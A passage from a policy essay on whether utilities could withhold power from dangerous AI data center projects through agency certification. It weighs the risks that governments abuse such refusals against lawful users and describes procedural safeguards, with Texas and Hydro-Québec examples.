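Utilities commonly wait for an inspector to approve a new building's wiring before they connect it, rather than inspecting the wiring themselves. In Québec, the distributor passes large requests for power to the government, which weighs considerations beyond the grid. An AI rule could work the same way, with a specialist agency certifying the site and the utility checking only that the certificate exists.

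This moves the judgment to people better placed to make it, but the agency needs legal powers, qualified staff and criteria that a court will uphold. Without them, the certificate becomes a formality. Lawmakers could also weaken the scheme by setting the threshold too high or exempting companies that already operate. In the United States, the states would probably have to set the conditions, and a developer could choose the state with the fewest.

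### Abuse against lawful users

A government that can refuse electricity to a dangerous AI project can also refuse it to a newspaper's web host, a rival of a favored company or a service that the opposition uses. It could also use questions about a site's customers to spy on them. Such abuse would be more tempting than misusing an emergency cut, because a delayed application attracts less attention than a blackout.

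The Texas pause shows how hard it would be to rule out favoritism. Nothing published suggests that SpaceX received its permit unfairly, but while the audit's findings remain secret, competitors cannot check whether officials treated every applicant alike. In February 2026, with the support of government decrees, Hydro-Québec proposed charging large data centers 13 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour (Hydro-Québec, *A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains*, 2026). A court struck down the decrees in October, but the utility said it would keep seeking the higher rates (BNN Bloomberg, *Hydro-Québec to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling*, 2026).

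Officials deciding about a site that will open in three years have time for the usual protections against abuse. They can publish the criteria, give written reasons for a refusal and let the applicant appeal before anyone loses power. They can share customers' names only with the agency that assesses the risk. The rule could expire after a fixed period unless lawmakers renewed it, so that a temporary measure would not become permanent by default. But a developer with enough money might then build a gas plant and wait for the rule to lapse.
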